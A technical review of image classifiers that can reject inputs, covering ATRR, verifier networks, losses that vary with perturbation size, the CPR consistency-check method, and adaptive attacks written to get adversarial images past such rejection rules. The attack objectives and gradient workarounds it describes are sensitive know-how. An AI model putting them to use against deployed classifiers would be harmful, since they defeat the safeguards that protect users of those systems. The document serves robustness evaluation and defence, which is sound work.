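The experiments dropped the double threshold and used only rectified confidence to reject inputs. Under a 100-step PGD attack at 8/255 on the classifier, the network was right on 58.2% of the images it accepted, compared with 57.3% for plain adversarial training with a confidence threshold. One line of the ablation study seems to show that the ATRR network does just as well when it rejects by ordinary confidence. If so, the small gain comes from the extra training signal, not the new score. Sharpening the probabilities in the extra loss helped more, raising accuracy under a ten-step attack from 58.4% to 61.1%, but accuracy on clean images fell from 86.9% to 85.2%.

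The 100-step attack ignored the rejection rule, so Pang and colleagues also designed attacks that raise the rectified confidence of a wrong answer. They report that ATRR still outperformed the confidence threshold under five such attacks. They also searched for the smallest change that both fools the classifier and avoids rejection. In the ℓ∞ norm, this change was about 2.6 times as large as the one needed only to fool the classifier. But the attacker had to reach a rectified confidence above the median of the training images. A threshold set there would reject about half of all ordinary images, so the test makes evasion look harder than it would be at a realistic threshold.

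### A second network as verifier

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) uses separate networks for classifying and rejecting, whereas ATRR shares most of its network between the two. It keeps an ordinary classifier with no adversarial training and trains a copy of it as a verifier. An input passes if the verifier's probability for the classifier's predicted class is above a threshold. The threshold differs by class and rejects about 5% of clean images.

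The verifier is trained on images perturbed to push the classifier towards a chosen wrong class and the verifier away from the true one. Its loss is cross-entropy with the true label on clean and perturbed images, plus a penalty when its predictions on clean images differ from the classifier's. The verifier is therefore an adversarially trained classifier, not a detector of perturbations, and the system rejects an image when this robust network disagrees with the non-robust classifier. If an attack causes the classifier to misclassify an image but the verifier still predicts the true class, the system rejects the image instead of returning the verifier's correct answer.

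The attack also includes a term that pushes the classifier's internal activations toward those of a genuine image of the wrong class. Using this term in training did not help detection. Under PGD attacks on both networks at 8/255, the verifier accepted 57.2% of the successful adversarial images on CIFAR-10, but only 51.1% when Vashagh and Razavi-Far trained without the term. The term improved the verifier's accuracy on clean images. Training against attacks on the verifier had a much larger effect on detection. Without it, the share of accepted images in one run rose from 53.8% to 99.8%.

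They compare the verifier with four detectors that compute a score from the ordinary classifier, such as its confidence, and attack each detector through its own score. All four accepted at least 98% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10. This is a fair test of those scores, but an adversarially trained network would be a better comparison. Mądry and colleagues' 2017 network, which cannot reject inputs, misclassified about 54% of CIFAR-10 images under PGD at the same budget. The attacks and networks differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable, but a system that accepts 57% of successful attacks does not clearly improve on that network.

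The verifier performed about equally well against two ℓ∞ attacks that it had not seen in training. Against an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 3.0, it accepted 95.6% of the adversarial images on CIFAR-10 and 94.5% on SVHN, but only 37.6% on STL-10, a dataset of larger photographs. That budget is six times the usual one for CIFAR-10, so a high failure rate on that dataset is not surprising.

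## What changes when the cost of rejection falls as the perturbation grows?

If rejection has a high cost for slightly perturbed images and a low cost for heavily perturbed ones, a good classifier labels the slightly perturbed images correctly. It rejects heavily perturbed images only when it would mislabel them, because a correct label has no cost. *Boosting Adversarial Robustness Using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing* (Addepalli, 2021) sets much the same goal of accepting weak attacks that an adversarially trained network can label and rejecting strong ones that it would probably misclassify.

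A deployed classifier can't measure the perturbation because it doesn't have the clean image. The designer can measure it during training, when the attack starts from a known clean image. One approach therefore includes the size of the perturbation in the training loss. Another leaves the training as it is and changes the decision rule, so that the classifier rejects based on a quantity computed from the perturbed image alone.

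### Changing the training loss

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers With a Reject Option*, a 2022 AAAI workshop paper, introduces stratified adversarial training with rejection (SATR), a method whose loss has separate terms for small and large perturbations.

CARL's rejection class and sum loss are enough to build a simple loss with this structure. Let p_y be the probability of the true class and p_⊥ that of the rejection class. For one image x, the loss is

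[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ α₀ε of −log p_y(x + δ) ] + λ · [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log(p_y(x + δ) + p_⊥(x + δ)) ]

The first term covers small perturbations, up to a fraction α₀ of the budget. It is low only if the network gives the true class a high probability, so a rejection raises it as much as a wrong answer does. The second term covers the whole ball and is low if the network either labels the image correctly or rejects it. If the network gives the rejection class a probability of 0.8 and the true class 0.1, this adds 2.30 to the loss for a small perturbation but only 0.11 (times λ) for a large one.

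The two terms correspond to the two kinds of error in the robust error with rejection, s(α₀). If the network rejects or misclassifies a small perturbation, p_y is at most 1/2 there, so the first maximum is at least 0.69. If it accepts a wrong answer anywhere in the ball, p_y + p_⊥ is at most 2/3 there, so the second maximum is at least 0.41. If both maxima stay below these values, the image adds nothing to s(α₀). In practice, the trainer searches for the maxima with PGD, which may miss the worst point.

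With α₀ = 0, the loss is CARL's, and rejecting any perturbed image carries no penalty. With α₀ = 1, the first term is the loss of ordinary adversarial training, and rejection has no advantage. The designer therefore has to choose both α₀ and λ before training. Suppose α₀ is 0.25 and an image lies at 0.1ε from a picture of a cat and at 0.9ε from a picture of a dog. The cat's first term favours the label "cat", while the dog's second term penalises it. If the two pictures are equally common, the loss at that image is lowest when p_cat = 1/(1 + λ) and the rest of the probability goes to rejection. So the network labels the image "cat" if λ is below 1 and rejects it if λ is above 1.

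Two existing methods suggest what happens at the extremes. CCAT has no term that raises the loss when the network rejects a slightly perturbed image, and it rejected almost every digit after a tiny change. RCD discourages rejection over the full budget, because one of its terms is the ordinary adversarial loss, which rises whenever the network rejects a perturbed image. When Chen and colleagues retrained RCD with PGD in place of the interval bounds, the networks rejected no clean images on MNIST or SVHN and 2.07% on CIFAR-10. At the training budget, their total robust loss was the same to three decimals under every rejection loss tested, as it would be for a classifier without rejection.

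A loss with a sharp cut-off at α₀ε may also produce a network that rejects nearly everything just beyond it, since rejecting lowers the second term as much as a correct label does and is probably easier to learn. That would suit a user with a step loss at α₀ but not one with a ramp. A designer who knew the rejection loss c(r) could instead use a single term,

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of −log( p_y(x + δ) + (1 − c(r)) · p_⊥(x + δ) ), where r = ‖δ‖

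Under the ramp with t = 1, the confident rejection above would have a loss of 2.30 at r = 0, 1.20 at a quarter of the budget, 0.69 at half, and 0.11 at the full budget. The attack used in training would have to look for rejections as close to the clean image as possible. This is awkward in the ℓ∞ norm because r is the largest change to any one colour value, so reducing the other changes does not lower it.

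Even a well-designed loss of this kind fixes the rejection cost at training time. Chen and colleagues assume that the designer does not know c(r) in advance, which is a good reason to leave it out of training.

### Distance to the boundary as a substitute for size

A classifier can use an image's distance from the decision boundary to decide whether to reject it. Adversarial training pushes the boundary away from the training images, ideally to a distance of at least ε, the largest perturbation allowed. If a clean image lies at a distance d from the boundary and an attacker moves it by r, it is still at least d − r from the boundary, so a small perturbation leaves a typical image well inside the region of its class. To get a wrong answer, the attacker has to move the image at least d to cross the boundary, which leaves at most ε − d to move it further. Many attacked images therefore end up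 just past the boundary, and a classifier that rejects everything nearby will reject them.

Rejecting inputs near the decision boundary helps with images slightly less than ε from the boundary and does some harm to those slightly further away, but an attacker needs a large perturbation to force a rejection of either. Suppose a classifier on CIFAR-10, where the budget is 8/255, rejects everything within 1.4/255 of a flat boundary. To force a rejection of an image that this rule protects from a wrong answer, the attacker needs a perturbation of at least 5.2/255, about two thirds of the budget. A rejection loss that falls as the perturbation grows penalizes such rejections less.

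Distance to the boundary isn't the same as confidence. Near an image, the top class's lead over the runner-up is roughly a linear function of the pixels, so the image's ℓ∞ distance to the boundary is about the lead divided by the sum of the absolute values of the lead's gradient. An image with a lead of 2 and a gradient sum of 100 is about 0.02 from the boundary, while an image with a lead of 1 and a gradient sum of 20 is about 0.05 away. A confidence threshold may reject the second image first, although an attacker has to change it more.

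The substitute causes errors in both rejection and acceptance. The classifier rejects some clean images that lie close to the boundary because they are hard to classify. It accepts other images that lie deep inside the wrong region, either because the attacker had more budget than was needed to cross the boundary or because the base classifier was already wrong about the clean image.

Laidlaw and Feizi raise a further objection to rules of this kind. In a two-dimensional example, they show that ordinary adversarial training needs a boundary that weaves between the points of two classes. A rule that rejects inputs near this boundary keeps the boundary's complicated shape, whereas a network that learns where to reject can use a simpler one. The objection is fair for methods that start from a network trained without rejection, because measuring the distance to a boundary will not help much if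 the network can't learn a good one.

### The CPR algorithm

Chen and colleagues turn the boundary rule into a working method called consistent prediction-based rejection (CPR). CPR runs a short PGD search whenever an ordinary classifier, the base classifier, labels an image. The search's settings are the consistency radius, the number of steps m and the step size η. For an input x, the algorithm does the following.

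1. Run the base classifier on x and record the predicted class y.
2. Start the search at x itself.
3. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss for class y at the current point, and move every colour value by η in the direction that raises the loss. This lowers the probability of y.
4. Bring back to the edge any value that has moved further from x than the consistency radius.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the search has taken m steps, and call the final point T(x).
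6. Run the base classifier on T(x). If it predicts a class other than y, reject x. Otherwise, accept x and output y.

The algorithm uses the predicted class because the true class is unknown at this stage. It uses T(x) only to test the prediction. If the base classifier labels x "dog" and T(x) "cat", the algorithm rejects the input, even if the image shows a cat.

The PGD search in CPR does almost the same thing as an attacker, but within a much smaller ball. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, the consistency radius is 0.0055, or 1.4 brightness levels, and the search takes ten steps of 0.001. A colour value that moves in the same direction at every step reaches the edge of the ball on the sixth step, leaving four for adjustments. On MNIST, the radius is 0.1, and the search takes 20 steps of 0.01.

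The search uses no random numbers, so CPR's decisions are reproducible, but this also lets an attacker who has the network compute T(x) for any candidate image before submitting it.

Chen and colleagues train the base classifier with either Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training or TRADES. For CIFAR-10, they train a ResNet-20, a fairly small network, for 110 epochs (passes through the training images) at a budget of 8/255. CPR needs a robust base classifier. An ordinary network's decision boundary is very close to most images, so the search would find another class almost everywhere, and CPR would reject nearly all inputs unless the radius were tiny.

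Checking for consistency is older than CPR, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. Tramèr used it in his proof, and Laidlaw and Feizi ran a version as a baseline in 2019. The distances they used on CIFAR-10 were about three and six times the radius in CPR, which is probably the main reason their baseline rejected far more clean images than CPR does.

### Choosing the consistency radius

The user decides what share of correctly classified clean images CPR may reject, then picks a radius at which CPR rejects about this share on a labelled validation set. Chen and colleagues chose 1% for MNIST and 5% for SVHN and CIFAR-10. They leave misclassified images out of this share because rejecting a mistake is a gain.

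Their results on clean test images can be used to check how well this worked. The table covers base classifiers with ordinary adversarial training. The last two columns are calculated from the base classifier's accuracy, CPR's rejection rate and CPR's accuracy on accepted images.

| Dataset | Consistency radius | Radius in brightness steps | Share of right answers rejected | Share of mistakes rejected |
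|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 25.5 | 1.2% | 67% |
| SVHN | 0.0055 | 1.4 | 4.1% | 48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0055 | 1.4 | 5.1% | 35% |

The share of correct answers that CPR rejects is close to the target on all three datasets. This is reassuring because the validation set had only 1,000 images, so the 1% target for MNIST is about ten images. CPR also rejects mistakes far more often than correct answers, so distance to the boundary does help identify errors. Chen and colleagues suggest that CPR can reject a majority of the base classifier's mistakes, but it did so only on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, about two thirds of the misclassified clean images lie too far inside the wrong class's region for the search to find another class.

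The consistency radius corresponds to δ in the theory, and Chen and colleagues found the same trade-off in their experiments. With a larger radius, robust accuracy was higher at α = 0 but lower at large α, and CPR rejected more clean images.

With an exact search, the base classifier would only need to be robust at the attack budget minus the consistency radius to prevent wrong answers. On MNIST, with an attack budget of 0.4 and a radius of 0.1, it would need to be robust at 0.3, the budget used in training. A base classifier that is robust at its training budget can therefore protect images against larger attacks than those used in training.

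The same subtraction helps much less on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 16/255, the base classifier has to be robust at about 14.6/255, but it was trained at only 8/255. Lowering the requirement to the training budget would take a radius of 8/255, and at that radius Laidlaw and Feizi's baseline rejected nearly half of all clean images.

Taking more steps, like increasing the radius, lets the search find more neighbours with a different class, so CPR rejects more inputs. Chen and colleagues found that more steps raised robust accuracy at α = 0 but could lower accuracy at large α, and that steps beyond ten usually made little difference. They considered 5, 10 and 15 steps for CIFAR-10. Five steps of 0.001 can change a colour value by at most 0.005, so the search cannot reach the edge of a ball of radius 0.0055. At least part of the benefit of going from five to ten steps may therefore come from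 searching a larger region rather than searching more thoroughly.

### One classifier for many rejection losses

CPR uses no rejection loss, either in training the base classifier or in the search. A mail company and a car maker could use the same network, and each could revise its cost of rejection without retraining. If the images change, they only need to choose a new radius on a fresh set of labelled examples. A network trained with the two-term loss would need retraining for each new α₀.

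Even with this flexibility, the best consistency radius depends on the rejection loss. For a step loss with α₀ = 0.1, the bound on the robust error is lowest when the radius is 45% of the attack budget, or 3.6/255 on CIFAR-10. This is more than twice the radius that Chen and colleagues chose. They set theirs by the rejection rate they would tolerate on clean images, without using the rejection loss.

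They have a good reason to be more cautious than the bound suggests. The total robust loss is measured with every input under attack. If the attacker can get a wrong answer accepted for an image, the loss is the same whether or not CPR also rejects the clean version, but that rejection matters to a user whose images are mostly clean. Choosing the radius by the total robust loss alone would therefore cause too many rejections in everyday use, and the limit on clean rejections corrects for this.

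A designer could also combine the two approaches by training a network to accept small perturbations and reject larger ones, then checking its accepted predictions for consistency. But this would require both a suitable loss and a search at test time, and it would again commit the user to the rejection cost assumed in training.

### What the search costs

An ordinary classifier labels an image with one forward pass, which computes the network's scores. CPR needs m forward and m backward passes to compute gradients, plus two forward passes for the predictions at x and T(x). This makes 22 passes on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and 42 on MNIST. If every pass took the same time, a machine that labels 1,000 CIFAR-10 or SVHN images a second without rejection would label about 45 with CPR. Backward passes usually take longer, so the slowdown may be greater.

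An implementation can save one forward pass by reusing the prediction's scores for the first step of the search, which starts at x. It can also stop the search as soon as a step produces a different class. Stopping early saves little computation on clean images, because each accepted image needs the full search and CPR accepts about nine in ten clean images on CIFAR-10.

CPR's extra computation hardly matters for a scanner that handles a few letters a second, but it could make CPR impractical for a car that has to process several camera streams at once. A large number of harmless images would also overload a server running CPR much sooner than one running only the base classifier. Chen and colleagues name the extra computation as a limitation and list defences that need less of it as future work.

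Addepalli's method avoids PGD's gradient search. Training forces one of the network's internal layers to follow a fixed probability distribution, so the classifier can draw random samples from that layer in training and in use. It then rejects inputs when its confidence is low. Each extra sample requires running only the layers after the random one, with no backward pass. But random samples show how the network behaves on typical variations of an input, while PGD looks for the worst one, so a few samples can agree even when the network classifies a nearby image differently.

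The linear estimate of the distance to the boundary would take even less computation, with one forward and one backward pass for the top class and its runner-up. But it relies on the gradient at a single point, and an attacker could look for an image where this gradient is misleadingly small.

### When the search misses a neighbour

PGD doesn't always find a neighbour with a different class within the consistency radius when one exists, so CPR can accept inputs that the exact boundary rule would reject. It never rejects an input that the exact rule would accept, because it rejects only when PGD has found such a neighbour.

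One half of the theorem behind the rule still holds for CPR even if the search is poor. If the base classifier is right far enough around a clean image, an attacker can't force CPR to reject a small perturbation of it. The other half, the limit on accepted wrong answers, holds only if the search succeeds. Suppose an attacker has pushed a CIFAR-10 image 1/255 past the boundary. The exact rule with a radius of 1.4/255 rejects it, but CPR accepts the wrong answer if its ten search steps don't get back across the boundary.

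A very confident prediction could cause such a failure, because the gradient of the cross-entropy loss can then vanish numerically, as it can in a PGD attack. The search then doesn't move, so T(x) equals x and CPR accepts the input without checking anything. This is unlikely to happen by accident, since adversarially trained networks tend to be underconfident, but an attacker can search for images that the network assigns to a wrong class with high confidence. Tests of CPR therefore need attacks that take its search into account.

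An attacker who defeats the search every time still has to fool the base classifier. If the base classifier labels an image correctly throughout the ball of radius ε, a failed search cannot produce a wrong answer. In the worst case, CPR accepts as many wrong answers as the base classifier gives without rejection, and the search wastes computing time. A network that learns to reject lacks this protection unless its training also makes its ordinary class predictions robust.

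### Certified checks and costs that depend on the input

A certified version of CPR could replace the search with interval bound propagation, the method that RCD uses in training. It would accept an input only if the bounds proved that the prediction is constant within the consistency radius. Computing the bounds takes about as much time as two ordinary passes, and an attacker could not exploit a neighbour that the search would have missed.

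The ball is also much smaller than the one RCD has to cover, with a radius of 1.4/255 instead of 8/255. The ranges therefore start out less than a fifth as wide and should be much tighter in the last layer. But the proof would still fail for some consistent inputs, so a rejection would no longer come with a neighbour that is classified differently, and the guarantee against forced rejections would be weaker. Training the network to keep its ranges narrow would reduce the problem but would probably lower clean accuracy somewhat.

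CPR could also partly accommodate costs that depend on the input by using a different consistency radius for each predicted class. A car maker might choose a large radius for "speed limit 100", because wrongly accepting that prediction is dangerous. An attacker trying to make another sign pass as this one would then have to push the image further past the boundary. But smaller changes to genuine "speed limit 100" signs would also be enough to cause a rejection.

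But the radius can depend only on the predicted class, since the classifier doesn't know the true one. If rejecting a stop sign has an especially high cost, the car maker can choose a small radius for the prediction "stop", which makes rejection less likely as long as the base classifier still recognises the sign. Once an attacker has pushed the image across the boundary, however, the radius of the wrong class applies, and if it is large, it may cause the rejection the car maker wanted to avoid.

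## How should a classifier with rejection be attacked in a fair test?

When an attack ignores the rejection rule, the selective classifier rejects many images that fool the base classifier. This makes the defence look strong, even though an attacker who knew the rule might have avoided rejection. Researchers tested most early detectors this way, and better attacks disproved many of the claims made about them.

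### Detectors that failed stronger tests

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detectors from seven papers. They considered an attacker who is unaware of the detector, one who knows its training method but not its parameters, and one who knows everything about it. Six of the ten detectors did much worse than people had believed, even against the unaware attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets.

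One of the ten, by Grosse and colleagues, gave the network an extra class for adversarial images, much like the rejection class in CARL and RCD. On MNIST, the new network detected 98.5% of the images that Carlini and Wagner had made to fool the original network. They then ran the same attack on the new network, and the attack succeeded on every image. The attack searches for the smallest perturbation that works, with no fixed limit on size, so the perturbation size measures robustness better than the success rate does. The average ℓ2 size rose only from 2.05 for the original network to 2.26 for the new one.

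Another detector, by Gong and colleagues, was a separate network with an output D(x) that is positive for images it considers adversarial. To fool both networks at once, Carlini and Wagner treated them as a single network with an eleventh class, whose score is

(D(x) + 1) · (largest of the ten class scores)

If the largest class score is positive, the eleventh class scores highest when D(x) is positive but not when D(x) is negative. The attack again succeeded on every image, with an average perturbation size of 2.31.

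The exact formula for the loss matters because the attack uses a constant to balance the loss against the size of the perturbation. If the loss varies by several orders of magnitude, no constant balances the two well. The combined score avoids this problem because it is mostly linear. Carlini and Wagner found that attacking with the most obvious loss often made a detector look much more robust than it was.

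*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one built after the defence is completely specified, using full knowledge of it. If the designer then changes the defence, the attacker has to account for the change. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to a final evaluation on test data.

In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues estimate that the share of new defences tested with adaptive attacks rose from almost none in 2017 to one third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But when they attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences, some of them detectors, they substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. Many of the original tests had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. The successful attacks used only known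 techniques and were simpler than the ones they replaced. However, no single attack would have worked on all thirteen defences, and they conclude that adaptive attacks can't be automated.

One of the thirteen was Roth and colleagues' detector, and Tramèr's later audit gave no reason to doubt their claim about it. A claim can therefore be consistent with the theory and still fail under a proper attack.

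### Two attacks for every input

The robust error with rejection, s(α), counts two kinds of error, so Chen and colleagues run two attacks on each input. The outer attack searches the ball of radius ε for an input that the classifier accepts and misclassifies. The inner attack searches the smaller ball of radius αε for an input that the classifier rejects. The original input counts as an error at α if either attack succeeds. The outer ball contains the inner one, so the outer attack also covers wrong answers close to the clean image.

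Suppose the outer attack succeeds on 40 of 100 images, and the inner attack at α = 0.25 succeeds on 30, including 22 of those 40. The robust error is then 48%, so the curve passes through 52% at α = 0.25. The evaluator runs the outer attack once and repeats the inner attack for each α. A rejected point that the inner attack finds at one α also counts at every larger α, so the score should not improve if a search at a larger α misses it.

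A weak outer attack raises the robustness curve at every α, while a weak inner attack can raise it only where α is above 0. Reporting only robust accuracy with detection requires no inner attack, because only rejections of clean images count as errors.

### An objective for each rejection rule

Attacks on ordinary classifiers usually maximise the cross-entropy for the true class, which is a poor objective when the classifier can reject. Suppose there are three classes and the classifier rejects any input on which its confidence is below 0.8.

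| Probability of the true class | Probabilities of the two wrong classes | Cross-entropy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 and 0.45 | 3.00 | rejected |
| 0.15 | 0.83 and 0.02 | 1.90 | wrong answer accepted |

The first output would have the higher loss, although the classifier accepts a wrong answer only with the second. Tramèr and colleagues call this kind of loss inconsistent, because even finding its maximum may miss a successful attack.

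Chen and colleagues therefore write separate objectives for each rejection rule. In the table, p_j is the probability of class j, p_⊥ is the probability of the rejection class, and A is the second output of ATRR. The outer attack runs once for each wrong class j and keeps the result with the highest value.

| Rejection rule | Inner attack maximises | Outer attack maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold, including CCAT | −log(largest class probability) | log p_j |
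| Extra rejection class (RCD) | log p_⊥ | log p_j |
| Rectified confidence (ATRR) | −log A − log(largest class probability) | log(A · p_j) |

With a confidence threshold, the inner attack spreads the probability as evenly as it can, and the outer attack concentrates it on one wrong class. The largest probability is awkward to optimise, because its gradient changes abruptly when one class overtakes another. Chen and colleagues replace the largest of the network's scores s₁ to s_K with the smooth function

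(1/τ) · log(exp(τs₁) + … + exp(τs_K)), with τ = 100

For two scores of 2.0 and 1.9, this function equals 2.0 to six decimals. With τ = 1 it would be 2.64.

With an extra rejection class, an attack that only lowered the probability of the true class might raise p_⊥ and cause a rejection. Pushing p_j, the probability of a wrong class j, towards 1 lowers both the true class's probability and p_⊥. Under ATRR, a confident wrong answer is still rejected if A is low, so the outer attack has to raise A and p_j together. The inner attack can succeed by lowering either A or the confidence.

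In their attacks on detector scores, Vashagh and Razavi-Far also measured how often a detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one, where 50% is no better than chance. When the detector used confidence as its score on CIFAR-10, the figure was 2.7%, so attacked images nearly always scored as more normal than clean ones. But they assigned each adversarial image only one target class, and an attacker who tried all nine wrong classes might get more than the reported 57% of images past their verifier.

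Attacking CPR requires more complicated objectives, because its decision depends on the base classifier's predictions at two points: the submitted image x′ and the point where the search ends, T(x′). To force a rejection, the attacker must make the two predictions differ. Chen and colleagues try three inner attacks.

- The low-confidence attack minimises the confidence at x′. The search lowers the probability of the predicted class further, so another class is likely to overtake it.
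- The consistent low-confidence attack minimises the confidence at both x′ and T(x′).
- The disagreement attack maximises log p_j(x′) − log p_j(T(x′)) for each class j, so that class j is probable at x′ and improbable at T(x′).

One outer attack maximises log p_j(x′) for each wrong class j, in the hope that the search can't overturn a very confident prediction. The other maximises log p_j(x′) + log p_j(T(x′)). If the product of these two probabilities exceeds 1/2, each probability does too. The base classifier then predicts j at both x′ and T(x′), and CPR accepts the wrong answer.

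The disagreement attack has no such guarantee. If the probability of "frog" falls from 0.05 at x′ to 0.001 at T(x′), the objective is 3.9, even if the base classifier predicts "dog" at both points and CPR accepts the image. A fall from 0.5 to 0.3 is much more likely to mean a rejection, but the objective is then only 0.5. Since the attack keeps the class with the highest objective, it may discard a rejected image in favour of an accepted one.

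### Getting a gradient through the search

Three of CPR's five objectives contain T(x′), which causes problems for gradient-based attacks. At each step, the search that computes T(x′) moves every colour value up or down by a fixed amount, depending only on the sign of a gradient. A slight change to x′ usually leaves these signs the same, but when one flips, T(x′) jumps, and gradients computed beforehand don't show that the jump is near.

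*Obfuscated Gradients* introduced backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) to get around such obstacles. The attacker runs the real defence to compute the objective, but to compute the gradient, replaces the part that causes the obstacle with a simple differentiable function. For CPR, each step of the attack works as follows.

1. Run the full search from x′ to find T(x′), and compute the network's output there.
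2. Compute the gradient of the objective at T(x′).
3. Use that gradient to change x′, as if T(x′) and x′ were the same point.

Chen and colleagues justify the third step by noting that the consistency radius is small, so T(x′) is always close to x′. A better justification is that T(x′) equals x′ plus an offset that depends on x′ only through the signs and the predicted class. The offset stays constant until one of these changes, so BPDA's approximation gives the true derivative everywhere except where the offset jumps.

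However, a colour value of T(x′) can jump by up to twice the consistency radius, or about 3 brightness steps on CIFAR-10 and 51 on MNIST. The larger jumps on MNIST should make attacks that use BPDA less reliable there.

Attacks on defences that use random numbers need another technique. Tramèr and colleagues describe expectation over transformation, in which the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. It would suit an attack on Addepalli's randomised classifier.

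### How hard the attacks try

Chen and colleagues optimize all their objectives using PGD with a momentum of 0.9, so each step partly continues in the direction of the earlier ones. Each run takes 200 iterations. For each step size, they start one run from the clean image and five from random points, whose distances from the clean image are spread evenly between 0 and the edge of the ball. They use three step sizes, from 0.001 to 0.01 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN and from 0.005 to 0.1 on MNIST. They count an image as an error if the attack succeeds with any step size.

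They then combine attacks in an ensemble and again count an image as an error if any of them succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients* had recommended scoring each image by the attack that works best on it. If two attacks each succeed on 30 of 100 images but never on the same one, either attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 70%, while the two together give 40%.

Chen and colleagues tested CPR with an ensemble of the three inner attacks, the two outer attacks and AutoAttack. They tested the other defences with one inner attack and two outer attacks, one of which is AutoAttack. They were right to use the wider range of attacks on their own method.

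The test takes a lot of computation. For each CIFAR-10 image, the outer attack through CPR's search takes 27,000 steps for the random starts alone (9 wrong classes × 5 starts × 3 step sizes × 200 iterations). Each step needs about 12 gradients, ten of them for CPR's own search. If no run stops early, a single image needs over 300,000 gradients, which may be why the robustness figures come from only 1,000 test images per dataset.

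### Attacking CCAT again

The effect of a better attack is clearest for CCAT. Stutz and colleagues had evaluated it with several attacks, including a version of PGD with backtracking, which adjusts its step size. Chen and colleagues trained CCAT networks with the original settings and compared this attack with their own outer attack for confidence thresholds. The table gives robust accuracy with detection in percent. For each dataset, Chen and colleagues count the smaller budget as seen in training.

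| Dataset | Budget | PGD with backtracking | New outer attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 88.5 | 83.2 |
| MNIST | 0.4 | 85.3 | 75.5 |
| SVHN | 8/255 | 64.1 | 45.3 |
| SVHN | 16/255 | 62.3 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.7 | 27.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 38.2 | 8.8 |

Doubling the perturbation budget on SVHN lowered CCAT's score by 36 points under the new attack, but by less than two points under the older one. The older result looked like evidence that a network trained to lose confidence on perturbed images would also reject larger perturbations. The older figures for 16/255 would have put CCAT well ahead of every other defence in the study on both SVHN and CIFAR-10.

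Both attacks search for a confident wrong answer, so the older one had the right objective. It ran for 1,000 iterations from each of ten random points, or 10,000 steps per image. The new attack uses shorter runs but searches separately for each wrong class and tries three step sizes, for a total of 27,000 steps from random starts. The comparison doesn't show which of these changes mattered most. One plausible explanation is that CCAT trains the network to give the classes nearly equal probabilities over much of the ball, so the gradient there is weak and small steps make little progress.

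### Which attacks worked best against CPR

The next table shows CPR's robust accuracy with detection, in percent, under each outer attack at the training budget. The last column combines all three attacks.

| Dataset | Base classifier | AutoAttack | Confident at x′ | Confident at x′ and T(x′) | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | adversarial training | 97.6 | 97.8 | 96.1 | 96.1 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 98.1 | 98.4 | 95.8 | 95.8 |
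| SVHN | adversarial training | 64.2 | 57.5 | 56.7 | 55.8 |
| SVHN | TRADES | 71.1 | 63.4 | 62.9 | 62.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 60.7 | 57.5 | 57.4 | 56.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 61.5 | 57.4 | 57.2 | 57.1 |

Relying on AutoAttack alone would have overstated CPR's accuracy by four to nine points on SVHN and CIFAR-10. Most of that difference comes from seeking a confident wrong answer, and attacking through the search adds less than one point. Attacking through the search has a larger effect on MNIST, where the search moves much further, and raises the error of the TRADES version from 1.6% to 4.2%.

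The inner attacks differ more. This table gives robust accuracy in percent at α = 1, where every rejection counts as an error. Each result uses the full outer ensemble.

| Dataset | Base classifier | Low confidence | Consistent low confidence | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | adversarial training | 50.9 | 12.3 | 65.8 |
| MNIST | TRADES | 7.6 | 5.1 | 0.4 |
| SVHN | adversarial training | 42.6 | 49.4 | 43.9 |
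| SVHN | TRADES | 51.0 | 56.1 | 54.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | adversarial training | 44.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRADES | 45.9 | 51.1 | 53.1 |

On SVHN and CIFAR-10, the simplest attack is the strongest, although it ignores the search. On MNIST, the disagreement attack is the weakest against one network and the strongest against the other. Using only that attack on the first network would have given 65.8% instead of at most 12.3%. Nobody could have known in advance which attack to choose, so there is good reason to use an ensemble of attacks.

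An ensemble of attacks still gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy, and its attacks may fail for the same reasons. Apart from AutoAttack, all the attacks on CPR use the same PGD procedure, and none of those that take gradients through CPR's search account for its jumps. Tramèr and colleagues suggest trying gradient-free attacks when a loss is hard to differentiate. AutoAttack includes one, but the ensemble has no gradient-free attack designed for CPR.

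Agreement between similar attacks can also mislead. The three ℓ∞ attacks on Vashagh and Razavi-Far's verifier gave results within half a point of each other on CIFAR-10. One of the three starts from AutoAttack's images but then refines them with PGD against the detector. The close match suggests the PGD settings hardly matter, but it is weak evidence of how an attack with a different objective would perform.

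The base classifier limits how far a better attack could lower CPR's robust accuracy. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the adversarially trained base network has a robust accuracy of 47.6% without rejection, and CPR has 56.7%. Only the difference of about nine points depends on the attacks' failure to get past CPR's search.

### Attacks on the rejection decision itself

An attacker can also leave the predicted classes alone and change only the confidence. *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy* (Galil and El-Yaniv, 2021) studies such attacks. Suppose a network labels 90 of 100 images correctly, and its confidence threshold rejects the ten mistakes. If an attacker lowers the confidence of the right answers and raises that of the wrong ones, the classifier may reject many right answers and accept all ten mistakes. The network's accuracy is still 90%, so monitoring accuracy alone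 would not reveal the attack.

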